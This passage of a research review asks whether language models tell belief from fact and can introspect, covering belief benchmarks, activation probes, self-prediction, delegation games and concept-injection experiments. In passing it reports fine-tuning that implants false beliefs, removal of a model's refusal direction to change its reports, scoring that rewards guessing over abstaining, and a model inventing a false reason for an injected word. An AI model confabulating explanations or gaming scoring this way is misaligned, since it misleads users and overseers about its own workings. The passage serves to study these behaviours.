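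| After opening it: "Will your friend, who hasn't looked, think there are crayons inside?" | Candies | No | No |

This procedure gives the right answer only to the first question. It would produce overconfidence on the second and the typical errors of three-year-olds on the last two. A language model could also answer the first kind of question correctly by putting "I believe that" in front of any statement it would otherwise make. Its reports would usually be accurate, but they would not be evidence that the model had any information about its own states.

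A person can supplement the procedure with other facts about the world. If she remembers that she has never looked inside the box, she can infer that she doesn't know what it contains. Players in Ackerman's game can do the same when they have left the room in the story. A language model asked for an obscure birthday usually can't make this inference, because it has no record of which documents it was trained on.

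### Models that correct the belief

Mirac Suzgun, James Zou and colleagues tested whether language models can distinguish what a speaker believes from what is true. They gave 24 models their benchmark, KaBLE, which has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), an interview with Zou, gives an example of the main failure. A user tells ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes people use. The model explains that the 10% figure is a myth instead of answering "10%".

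The table gives average results from *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the study. The last two rows show how much less likely the models were to acknowledge a false belief than a true one.

| | Models released before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on whether a true statement is true | 84.8% | 91.1% |
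| Correct on whether a false statement is true | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Shortfall for false beliefs, "I believe that…" | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Shortfall for false beliefs, "Mary believes that…" | 15.5% | 1.6% |

Newer models were better than older ones at judging facts and had almost no trouble with Mary's false beliefs, but they were hardly better at acknowledging the user's false beliefs. Zou concludes that models don't have a complete or consistent picture of the person they are talking to, and says that even reasoning models showed the problem.

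If models couldn't represent a belief separately from the facts, they should have failed on Mary's beliefs too, so her results suggest a narrower explanation. Developers train chatbots to be helpful and accurate, and correcting a user's false statement is often helpful. The question is also unusual, because people who ask someone else whether they hold a belief usually want to hear whether it is true.

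### Answering a different question

A retest from August 2026 supports this explanation. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open-weight models on 1,000 statements from KaBLE, half of them false. Each prompt had the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" and offered the options yes, no and undeterminable. They repeated the test with 17 other expressions in place of "believe", such as "suppose" and "am certain".

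When users said they "believe" a statement, the models were on average 28 percentage points more accurate if the statement was true than if it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "vaguely remember" and reversed with "seriously doubt", where models were less likely to acknowledge a user's doubt about a true statement than about a false one. We would expect this reversal if the models were often judging whether the user *should* doubt the statement.

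The models' written reasoning also suggests this. In 43% of 9,000 responses, they mainly checked whether the statement was true. In one case, a user supposed that Pope Urban III had called the First Crusade to recover the Holy Land from Buddhist rule. Gemma 3 12B corrected both the pope and the religion, and answered "no". When the statement was false, the models were right in 25% of the responses where they mainly checked the facts, and in 76% of the others.

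A difficult statement might cause both the fact-checking and the error, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. In one version, they reminded the model that its job was to answer the question about the user's stated belief, not to check facts. The table shows how often each model acknowledged the user's belief, using the word "believe".

| Model | True belief | False belief | False belief, told not to check facts |
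|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41% | 25% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 51% | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 96% | 79% | 97% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 85% | 28% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 92% | 35% | 87% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99% | 85% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 94% | 33% | 96% |

In all three families, accuracy on false beliefs rises with the number of parameters. The apparent exception, Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B, performs like the small models and uses only about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. But adding one sentence to the prompt lets most small models do about as well as the large ones. The larger models therefore seem mainly to be better at recognizing which question the user is asking.

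However, the instruction may not have made the small models take beliefs into account. The correct answer in this test is always "yes", so a model that answered "yes" to every question would score 100%. Nguyen and Salim moved "yes" to different positions among the options, which rules out a preference for the first option, but they didn't include questions with the answer "no". They suggest adding some, such as "I believe X. Do I not believe X?"

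They also tried to reduce fact-checking by intervening inside the models to make them pay less attention to the statement while generating their answers. This worked in only one of the ten models, Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%. Its accuracy in judging whether false statements were true fell only from 83% to 80%, so it hadn't just become more inclined to say "yes".

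These models answer a question about the user's belief by considering the world, a procedure called transparency that works only for a speaker's own present beliefs. Three-year-olds make the same kind of error about Maxi's belief, but many models, unlike the children, stop making it when told which question to answer.

Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed models such as GPT or Claude. Results from a different test suggest that such models have improved at tracking beliefs but still do it inconsistently. The test counts an item as correct only if a model correctly answers every version of its question. *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* reports that the best score in 2023 was GPT-4's 12.3, and that GPT-5.5 has since scored 67.4, compared with 87.5 for people.

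### "It is raining, but I don't believe it"

A model might separate belief from fact in other people's sentences without understanding what a speaker does when she asserts something. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed in 1942 that nobody can sensibly say, "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is." Both halves could be true, since it often rains without a person knowing. But by asserting that it is raining, the speaker presents herself as believing it, and she then denies that she does. Transparency helps explain why the sentence sounds absurd, because a speaker who has concluded that it is raining has also settled whether she believes it.

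*Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 sentences of this type. Asked whether a character called Robin was making sense, the models overall accepted such sentences less often than ordinary ones and more often than plain contradictions, as people do. Their acceptance also depended on the situation. When Robin was reading the first half from a worksheet and adding her own comment, models with a reasoning trace accepted the sentence 53 percentage points more often. The same classroom setting raised acceptance of ordinary sentences by only 6 points, so it didn't just make any sentence seem reasonable.

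Zheng and colleagues then asked whether the models reached these judgments by reasoning about Robin's mind. They used a theory of communication in which a listener works out a speaker's state $s$ from her utterance $u$ by considering when she would say it:

$$L(s \mid u) \propto P(s)\,S(u \mid s).$$

Here $P(s)$ is how likely the state was beforehand, and $S(u \mid s)$ is how likely the speaker is to say $u$ in that state. If a model gives Robin zero probability of saying something in a certain state, it should rule out that state when she says it.

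The researchers asked each model to predict what a character would say and to judge what could explain a statement, and most models gave inconsistent answers. In one scenario, Robin has good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but can't bring herself to believe it. Most models predicted that she would say it wasn't safe, and never predicted that she would say, "It's safe, but I don't believe it." Yet when Robin did say this, they accepted the same scenario as a possible explanation. Such inconsistencies were more common when the models wrote reasoning traces.

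In the earlier tests, Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore in more than 89% of their traces. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models had learned the paradox as a fact about sentences. But a trace doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, and we don't know how consistent people would be if they gave the same ratings. The result is still a reason to be cautious about any test that philosophers have discussed at length in print, including questions about whether a model might be wrong.

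### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by training probes on a model's activations, as Liu and colleagues did to detect unsolvable math problems. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that Marks and Tegmark (2024) found that truth corresponds roughly to a direction in a model's activation space. Li and colleagues (2023) had shown that pushing activations along such a direction can make a model's answers more truthful.

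Other probes detect what a character in a story believes. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, trained probes on two models with 7 billion parameters. Some probes detected whether a belief matched what the story's main character could know, and others detected whether it matched the view of an all-knowing "oracle". Both kinds worked, though the models' activations generally represented the oracle's view more clearly. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports similar success with a model given videos of a simple grid world.

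As with the unsolvable problems, finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", followed by an unfinished sentence about what Anna thinks or what is in fact the case. A probe on the activations at the color word could distinguish perfectly between colors that belonged to Anna's belief and colors that belonged to reality. But when the researchers changed the part of those activations that controlled the answer, they changed answers about belief and answers about reality almost equally, because that part stored a color without marking whether it was the believed or the real one.

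To separate Anna's belief from the truth, the models relied on activations at the end of the unfinished sentence. The researchers could make a model answer with the color Anna believed instead of the real one, or the reverse, by copying in a small part of these activations from another text. That text was about a different object in a different color, which never appeared in the answer, so the change had switched the model from one point of view to the other without supplying a new answer. Removing the part associated with belief from OLMo-2-7B reduced its correct answers about Anna's belief from 96% to zero, which shows that the model normally relies on that part.

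The ability seems to appear as models get larger. In a harder version, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna paint it. Three models with about 3 billion parameters couldn't reliably complete "Carol thinks the cup is" correctly, and their answers tended to depend on which color came last. Three models with 7 billion parameters could, whatever the order of the colors. Steele and colleagues caution that the exact threshold depends partly on how they prompted the models.

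These experiments show that mid-sized models can keep a character's belief apart from what a text presents as fact, but not that a model can treat its own view as a belief that might be false. Steele and colleagues use "reality" to mean what the text presents as fact, and the oracle in the study by Zhu and colleagues is never wrong. In both studies, the model has no false belief of its own that researchers could distinguish from the truth.

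Probes trained on true and false statements come closer, because they concern what a model has learned about the world. But if the model has learned a falsehood, the probe may well classify it as true, since the model has no other access to the facts. Developers can create such cases deliberately. According to *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Slocum and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning can implant false beliefs that behave much like genuine knowledge, unless they contradict basic facts. Researchers could take a model with an implanted falsehood, give it one unfinished sentence about what it believes and another about what is true, and look for a switch like the one between Anna's belief and reality. If the model used the same activations for both sentences, it would be using "I believe" only to say that something is true.

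## Do models read their own internal states when they report on themselves?

Language models report on themselves when they say things like "I'm not sure" or "I would have answered B". Such reports can be accurate because the question reveals the answer, because the training text describes how language models behave, or because something inside the model carries information about the model's own processing. Only in the last case would the model be introspecting.

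### Two conditions

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The first is privileged access, which means that the report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone. A model's doubt about an obscure academic's birthday doesn't meet this condition, because the name alone is enough reason to doubt. But if two models have read different text, and only the one that learned the birthday is confident, the difference in their confidence reflects something that isn't in the question.

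The second condition, second-order computation, requires the report to come from a representation *of* the first-order state, which is the state that does the task. Everything a model does uses its activations, so using them isn't enough. A model that labels a film review as negative reads the label off its activations, but we don't call that introspection. Singh and colleagues also imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations get unusually large. Its reports could be accurate, and an outsider who saw only the prompt couldn't match them, yet the rule doesn't represent the activations as activations. Carruthers raises the same objection to the claim that monkeys introspect when they bet well on their answers.

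Researchers can't tell from accuracy whether a model meets the second condition, because the simple rule and a genuine monitor may give the same reports. They need cases where the two would give different reports, or evidence about how the model produces its report.

The standard assumes a dedicated ability to inspect one's own mind. Carruthers's one-system theory holds that people interpret themselves instead, and Byrne's theory holds that they look to the world. If either theory is right, human self-reports might often fail the standard too. Singh and colleagues accept that models could more easily have these kinds of self-knowledge, but they think phrases such as "introspective awareness" suggest the stronger kind.

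### Predicting one's own answers

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, tested for privileged access by having two models predict the same behavior. For example, they asked a model whether it would give an odd or even number when asked to continue a certain series. They then gave it the series in a separate conversation and checked the prediction. The model had to predict without a reasoning trace.

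Before fine-tuning, the models predicted their own behavior about as well as if they had always guessed the most common answer. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behavior and tested it on new sets of questions. GPT-4o's average accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained GPT-4o on the behavior of a different model, Llama 70B, using as many examples as Llama had received. Llama still predicted its own behavior 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. When the researchers changed a model's behavior through further training, its predictions about itself changed too, even though it had received no new examples of self-prediction.

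This is good evidence of privileged access, at least relative to the other model. But the model may work out the next number and check whether it is even, which Binder and colleagues call self-simulation. Another model might work out a different number, which would explain the advantage. In that case, the model gets the property from the number, not from a representation of its own state. Evans's example about a third world war has the same structure.

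The ability was also narrow. Models couldn't predict properties of long outputs such as stories, and the training didn't help on related tasks that required self-awareness. GPT-3.5 did notably worse than GPT-4o and Llama 70B, but the three models differ in training as well as size, so this comparison is weak evidence about scaling.

Singh and colleagues consider a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) better controlled. Plunkett's team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose apartments, refrigerators and other things on behalf of 100 imaginary people. Each person was assigned random weights for five features, and the training data showed the choices but not the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave weights that correlated with those behind their actual choices ($r = 0.54$ and $0.50$). The same models without the fine-tuning could not guess the weights ($r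 = 0.10$ and $-0.01$), so the fine-tuned models weren't relying on common sense. But the training may have stored a general fact, such as "price matters most to this person", which the model later retrieves without monitoring any decision.

Other results are negative. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, cite work by Song and colleagues (2025) in which some smaller models failed to introspect about their knowledge of language. In another 2025 paper, Song and colleagues argue that outperforming one other model is not enough to show introspection. They would require a model's self-reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less, so a method that matched the self-reports would count against introspection.

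### Handing over the hard questions

Before creating the game about apples and boxes, Ackerman tested whether models can act on their confidence. The test, called the Delegate Game, borrows its design from experiments in which animals can decline a trial. A model first answers several hundred hard questions alone. It then sees the questions again and tries to maximize its team's score by either answering each one or handing it to a teammate, whose record on similar questions appears in the prompt.

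Suppose the model and the teammate would each get half of the questions right, independently of each other. If the model delegates at random, the team also gets half right. If it delegates exactly the questions it would get wrong, the team gets 75% right.

A model could delegate sensibly just by noticing which questions look hard. To correct for this, Ackerman used a partial correlation, which measures how closely two things are related once the influence of others has been removed. With a single cue $z$, the partial correlation between being right ($x$) and choosing to answer ($y$) is

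$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

If a model's being right and its choosing to answer correlate at 0.4, but each also correlates at 0.6 with how easy the question looks, the correlation falls to about 0.06 after controlling for apparent ease. Almost all of the apparent self-knowledge would then come from how easy the question looks. Ackerman controlled for several cues, including topic and length, and for some models also controlled for the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

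Many models still delegated more of the questions they had got wrong alone, but the highest partial correlation for any of 17 models on any of four question sets was 0.3. A more sensitive measure replaces correctness with the model's uncertainty when it first answered, calculated as the entropy $H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ of its probabilities for the options. Entropy is low when one option has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread across several. With this measure, the best model's correlation was almost 0.5. This suggests that models can use an internal signal related to their uncertainty, even when that uncertainty is a poor guide to whether they are right.

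Models seldom gained much from this signal. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team outscored its better member, by 5.4 points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Surface cues often predicted delegation as well as the internal signal did, and they could mislead models. For example, several models tended to delegate questions with numerical answers, although they did better than average on them. Post-training also seems to affect delegation. Some models rarely delegated even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models nearly always leaned toward answering. An earlier report on the same research, *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, found that Claude models used their confidence better than their general ability would suggest, and Gemini models used it worse.

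The controls don't fully establish privileged access, because a model may pick up signs of difficulty that nobody measured. A stricter check would test whether a different model's uncertainty predicts the delegations equally well. Kadavath and colleagues ran a similar check on P(IK).

In Ackerman's other test, the Second Chance Game, a model is told that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without being shown that answer, and has to choose again. A model that can work out what it would have said should avoid that option. For comparison, Ackerman also told models that their response "was lost in transmission". Many models changed their answers more often when told they were wrong, but even the best did so only about half as much as they should have. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, guessing at random, picking implausible options or adding noise couldn't explain the pattern. As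 with Binder's number series, though, the model needs only to generate its preferred option and treat it as false, without representing it as its own earlier answer.

### Labels made from activations

Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) tested more directly whether models can report their activations. As Singh and colleagues describe the experiment, a model reads short descriptions of actions, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers then divide the descriptions into two groups by how far the model's activations lie along some direction. In a fresh conversation, they show the model descriptions labelled by group and ask it to label new ones. Models did this better than chance, which Ji-An's team took as evidence that the models were monitoring their own activations.

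But in one version, the direction came from a probe trained to detect unethical actions. A model could learn from the examples that "loved her" belongs in one group and "hated her" in the other without reading its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The resulting direction was just as real a feature of the activations but no longer matched any obvious property of the text. Accuracy fell almost to what a model would get by always choosing the larger group.

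Another version used the direction along which the activations varied most. Here Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them. The classifiers did at least as well as the models. Results were similar for Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

The same check undermined a later study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). Their models had to report how strongly they held to a fact, such as Paris being the capital of France, when the prompt gave Rome as the capital. Classifiers given only the embeddings for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did this as well as the models or better.

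These controls show that success didn't require introspection, but not that the models have none. Perhaps no part of the model needs to track an arbitrary direction in the activations. People can't report the firing rate of a random group of their neurons either, and we don't conclude from this that they can't tell when they are unsure.

The problem of probes reading labels from the input also affects a study that seems to show a large effect of scale. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) looked for six "metacognitive states", including self-assessed capability and perceived risk. They put different sentences in front of the same questions and trained probes to tell the resulting activations apart. Average accuracy rose from 63% in a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model to 85% at 14 billion and almost 100% at 30 billion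 and 235 billion. It was only 74% in a 109-billion-parameter Llama model.

For self-assessed capability, one sentence described the model as a mathematical expert, and the other described it as a small model that often makes mistakes. The probe thus had to detect which sentence was in the prompt. In the 30-billion-parameter Qwen, its accuracy was 90% after the first layer, where the probe for "computational effort" was perfect. This is more like recognizing the word "expert" than assessing one's ability. Some other signals, such as whether the intended reader was a researcher or a five-year-old, became clear only in deeper layers, but they also came from instructions in the prompt.

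The representations do affect behavior, since pushing the 14-billion-parameter model's activations toward the "expert" side raised its accuracy on math problems from 25% to 44%. Larger Qwen models may therefore represent their assigned role more distinctly. To show self-assessment, though, the probe would have to predict which questions a model will get right when the wording around them stays the same.

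### Detecting an injected concept

A researcher can avoid the problem of clues in the input by changing the activations and leaving the text alone. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using a method that Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) describes as "targeted digital neurosurgery". To find the pattern for bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. This gives a vector $v$, which the experimenter can add to the activations $h$ at some layer with strength $\alpha$:

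$$h' = h + \alpha v.$$

Researchers told the models that a "thought" might be injected, then asked whether they detected one and what it was about. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept on about 20% of trials. None of the standard Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one.

A model injected with the bread vector will sooner or later mention bread, and could then infer from its own output that something was wrong. In the successful cases, however, the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept, so it wasn't relying on that inference. Answering "yes" when asked about an injection also takes an extra step, because the bread vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes". Injections didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

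In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's earlier reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. Models usually called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations *before* that word, Opus 4.1 more often said the word was intentional and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently using its earlier activations, as well as the text, to judge whether the output was its own. This resembles a person checking what she intended, though the made-up reason shows that an accurate signal can come with a false explanation.

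Lindsey requires a report to be accurate and to depend on the state it describes through a process inside the model. The report must also derive from an internal representation of the state itself, a requirement close to Singh's second condition. Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this last requirement.

### Something is wrong, but what?

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injection test on the largest open models in the Qwen and Llama families, using 821 concepts. At the best layers, and counting only coherent replies, Qwen detected 54% of the injections and Llama 32%. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. But the models named the right concept in at most 14% of trials.

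When Qwen named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time, and "apple" was also Llama's most common mistake. If the models could partly identify the injected concept, their wrong guesses should tend to be related to it, but they weren't. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones. When the researchers stopped the injection before the model began its reply, detection hardly changed, but mentions of the right concept fell sharply at the later layers. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. They compare this to Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's theory that people often make up the reasons for their own behavior.

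Some of the reported detections may not be real. At many layers, injection made Qwen as likely to report that another model had received a thought as to report that it had received one itself. Even at a layer where its reports about itself were more common, it claimed to feel as if it had hands in 29% of trials, and answered "yes" in 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported an injected thought more often than it gave any of these absurd answers, so there is a real effect at such layers, but a raw detection rate overstates it.

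Singh and colleagues asked what the remaining effect consists of. With only normal and injected trials, "someone changed my activations" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two, they added a third kind of trial, in which the prompt began with lines such as "You are obsessed with sushi" and they injected nothing.

Several open models reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial. But Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often labeled suggestive prompts as injections when they could answer only "injection" or "nothing happened". When the researchers added a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt, Llama-3.1-70B did little better than chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. In all, four open models frequently mistook a suggestive prompt for an injection.

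These models may still be able to detect their own states. A prompt about an obsession with sushi also changes the activations, so a model might detect an unusual preoccupation but misidentify its source. Similarly, a person can be right that she has a tune in her head without knowing whether she heard it on the radio. Singh and colleagues grant this, and they don't treat identifying the source as a test of second-order representation. But the suggestive lines were visible to the model, and if it can't use them to tell the two situations apart, we have little reason to think that its answer "injection" refers to its activations in particular.

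### Inside the detector

Examining the mechanism might help distinguish a monitor from a simple trigger if behavior can't. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces the mechanism in Gemma 3 27B, which detected 39% of the injections at the setting the researchers used most. Components in the later layers, which they call gates, push the model toward answering "No" by default. An injected concept activates some of the many "evidence carriers" in earlier layers, which suppress the gates and allow a "Yes". When the researchers reset the main gates to their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%.

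Detection involves more than a single direction that happens to favor "Yes". In 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, adding the difference between the two concepts' vectors triggered detection, and so did subtracting it. A simple linear effect would favor "Yes" in only one of those directions. Naming the concept relied on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, as Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest.

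Macar and colleagues also found when in training the ability appears. Gemma's pretrained base model reported injections about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers published the intermediate versions, fine-tuning on sample answers didn't help. The model began to distinguish trials with an injection from those without only after preference training, in which a model learns to favor the better of two answers. That training included no injections, and preference data from any one subject area produced some of the effect. The effect disappeared when the researchers randomly swapped the better and worse answers.

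Post-training can also hide a model's ability to detect injected concepts. Removing the direction associated with refusing requests from Gemma's activations raised its detection rate at a lower injection strength from 11% to 64%, with a 7% false-alarm rate. Training the model to deny having thoughts may therefore suppress true reports along with false ones. Adding one trained vector raised the detection rate for new concepts by 75 percentage points without false alarms. So a low score on Lindsey's test doesn't mean that a model lacks the information.

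Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, reply to the objection that these results are only anomaly detection. They showed models ten labeled words and injected a concept at one of them, or at none. The model had to give that word's label or answer "none". The text was the same in every case. The researchers scored only the first token of the reply, so the model couldn't learn anything from its own output, and no other model had to grade the answer.

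| Model | Named the right position | Answered "none" when there was no injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Guessing the position at random would be right 10% of the time. Accuracy was below 10% when the researchers made random changes of the same size, so the models weren't just responding to large activations. But the researchers chose favorable conditions, including the 300 concepts that each model located best in preliminary tests.

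Zou and colleagues found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. One group influenced whether the model reported any position, and the other, one or two heads in a later layer, influenced which position it reported. When the researchers gave the two groups activations from injections at different positions, the models named the injection position supplied to the later heads about 38–40% of the time and the other position 3–5% of the time. The researchers consider detecting a change in one's own activations to be introspection if the report depends on the change, comes through an internal route and doesn't merely translate the change into words.

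That answers the objection that models can only register a vague disturbance, but it doesn't meet Singh's second condition. A mechanism that finds the odd one out among ten positions could work the same way whether or not it represents the oddity as a fact about the model. Singh and colleagues suggest looking for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that the model also uses for other purposes, such as hedging. Macar's gates are an obvious candidate. If they also relaxed when a model was about to make up someone's birthday, that would be some evidence that the detector monitors the model's processing more generally. Some such everyday use seems likely. Lindsey notes in the 2026 version of the paper that models never encounter injections during training, so the mechanism must have developed for something else. Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation of the results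 is a set of separate, narrow circuits.

### Confidence, introspection and size

| Test | Could the input alone explain success? | Explanation without second-order representation | Trend with size or capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting one's own answers | Unlikely, since a trained rival did worse | The model works out the answer and checks it | Too few models to say |
| Delegating hard questions | Partly | Uncertainty directly favors delegating | Newer, more capable models did better |
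| Labels made from activations | Yes | The model sorts the sentences by meaning | Similar at 8 and 70 billion parameters |
| Detecting an injection | No | The model reacts to anything unusual | Best in the most capable Claude models, otherwise unclear |
| Locating an injection | No | Attention heads find the odd position | 4 billion parameters beat 8 billion |

Ackerman's Delegate Game is the best evidence here that models can use an internal signal of confidence. The signal is weak and mixed with cues from the question, but it guides a choice, as it does in a monkey that declines a test. It also seems to be getting stronger, because the correlation between delegation and a model's own entropy has risen. That correlation doesn't depend on how cleanly token probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones, which also improves in better models and could by itself make their delegation look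 wiser. This trend can't show that size is the cause, since the newer models also had different post-training.

No experiment so far establishes introspection in the strong sense. The injection studies come closest, because they ensure that the report has an internal cause and have begun to trace the mechanism behind it. Their results don't consistently improve with model size. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best among the models Lindsey tested, but among the rest, more capable models didn't reliably do better. Qwen, with 235 billion parameters, detected more injections than Llama, with 405 billion. The clearest change came from preference training, which left the model's size unchanged.

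Even a perfect injection detector might not help a model much in recognizing what it doesn't know. When a model invents a birthday, nobody has tampered with its activations, and the detector may not flag a plausible date for an unfamiliar name as unusual.

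## Does self-knowledge come from scale or from training aimed at it?

To stop a model from inventing people's birthdays, a developer can build a larger model, which will have learned more of them, or train the existing model to recognize which ones it hasn't learned. Companies usually change both size and training between releases, so the effects are easy to confuse. Looking at what each stage of training rewards helps separate them.

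### Learning from other people's ignorance

People wrote most of the text in pretraining data, and when they wrote "I don't know", they were describing their own knowledge. Someone who doesn't know an academic's birthday seldom writes about it, while an obituary writer looks it up. Text about birthdays therefore contains many dates and few admissions of ignorance, and neither depends on which birthdays a model will retain.

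The proofs by Kalai and colleagues include a simplified version of this situation. Suppose writers asked about a birthday give the correct date 95% of the time and otherwise write "I don't know". A model that matches these frequencies will also give a date 95% of the time when asked about a person whose birthday it has never seen. If it spreads its guesses evenly, 364 out of 365 of those dates will be wrong. The model writes "I don't know" only as often as the writers did, although they usually knew the date and it never learned it.

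Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can't avoid such errors while still matching its training text. They turn the model into a test of whether an answer is valid, by checking whether it gives the answer more than a certain probability. If this test misclassifies a share $e$ of answers, half of them valid and half wrong, the model's own error rate is at least

$$2e - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

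where $|V|$ is the number of valid answers to a question and $|E|$ the number of plausible wrong ones. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in the text.

For the unfamiliar birthday, the valid answers are the true date and "I don't know", and the other 364 dates are wrong. The test accepts "I don't know" but rejects every date, including the true one, so $e$ is half of 95%, or 0.475. A model that matches the text has a $\delta$ of zero and must be wrong at least 94% of the time. A model that always outputs "I don't know" is never wrong, but its $\delta$ is 0.95, because it uses the phrase every time and the writers used it 5% of the time.

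Pretraining pushes $\delta$ toward zero, so it discourages a model from admitting ignorance more often than the writers did. A larger model trained on more text will encounter fewer unfamiliar birthdays, but the same pressure applies to the rest. Pretraining still leaves a usable trace of ignorance, because the model spreads its probability over many dates instead of concentrating it on one.

Fine-tuning on sample answers can repeat the problem. If the answers contain facts that the model never learned, they train it to state things it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on new information at first reduced false answers and later increased them.

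### When guessing pays

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to abstain only if abstaining scores better than guessing. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions with four options each, two models both know 60 of the answers and have no idea about the other 40. One abstains on those 40, while the other guesses and gets ten right. The table shows their scores if a correct answer earns one point and abstaining earns none.

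| Points lost per error | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1/3 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |

If errors carry no penalty, a model that guesses ranks above one that abstains, even though it knows no more. For a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right, abstaining scores better on average once the penalty exceeds a third of a point. For a random guess at a birthday, which is right once in 365 times, any penalty above 1/364 of a point is enough. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, only WildBench gives any credit for abstaining. Another language model grades the answers on a ten-point scale, and the grading instructions may still place "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains a falsehood.

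Kalai and colleagues want test instructions to state confidence thresholds, which would also help show whether a model uses its own confidence to decide when to abstain. A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the threshold is 75% and abstain when the threshold is 90%. If it had merely learned to avoid certain kinds of question, its behavior wouldn't change with the threshold.

Kalai and colleagues show which behavior the tests reward, but they didn't train the same model under both scoring rules. Developers also have private tests, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that some kinds of post-training have reduced false answers, including common misconceptions. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention dropped after fine-tuning for reasoning. We would expect this if that training rewarded only correct answers, though the drop could have other causes.

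A penalty also can't create information about which answers are wrong. To abstain selectively, a model needs a signal that varies with its chance of being right.

### Training models to predict their own accuracy

A developer can get the missing labels from the model itself by asking it thousands of questions and recording which ones it gets right. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) did this with ten open models, nearly all with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without a reasoning trace. The paper defined accuracy on a question as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

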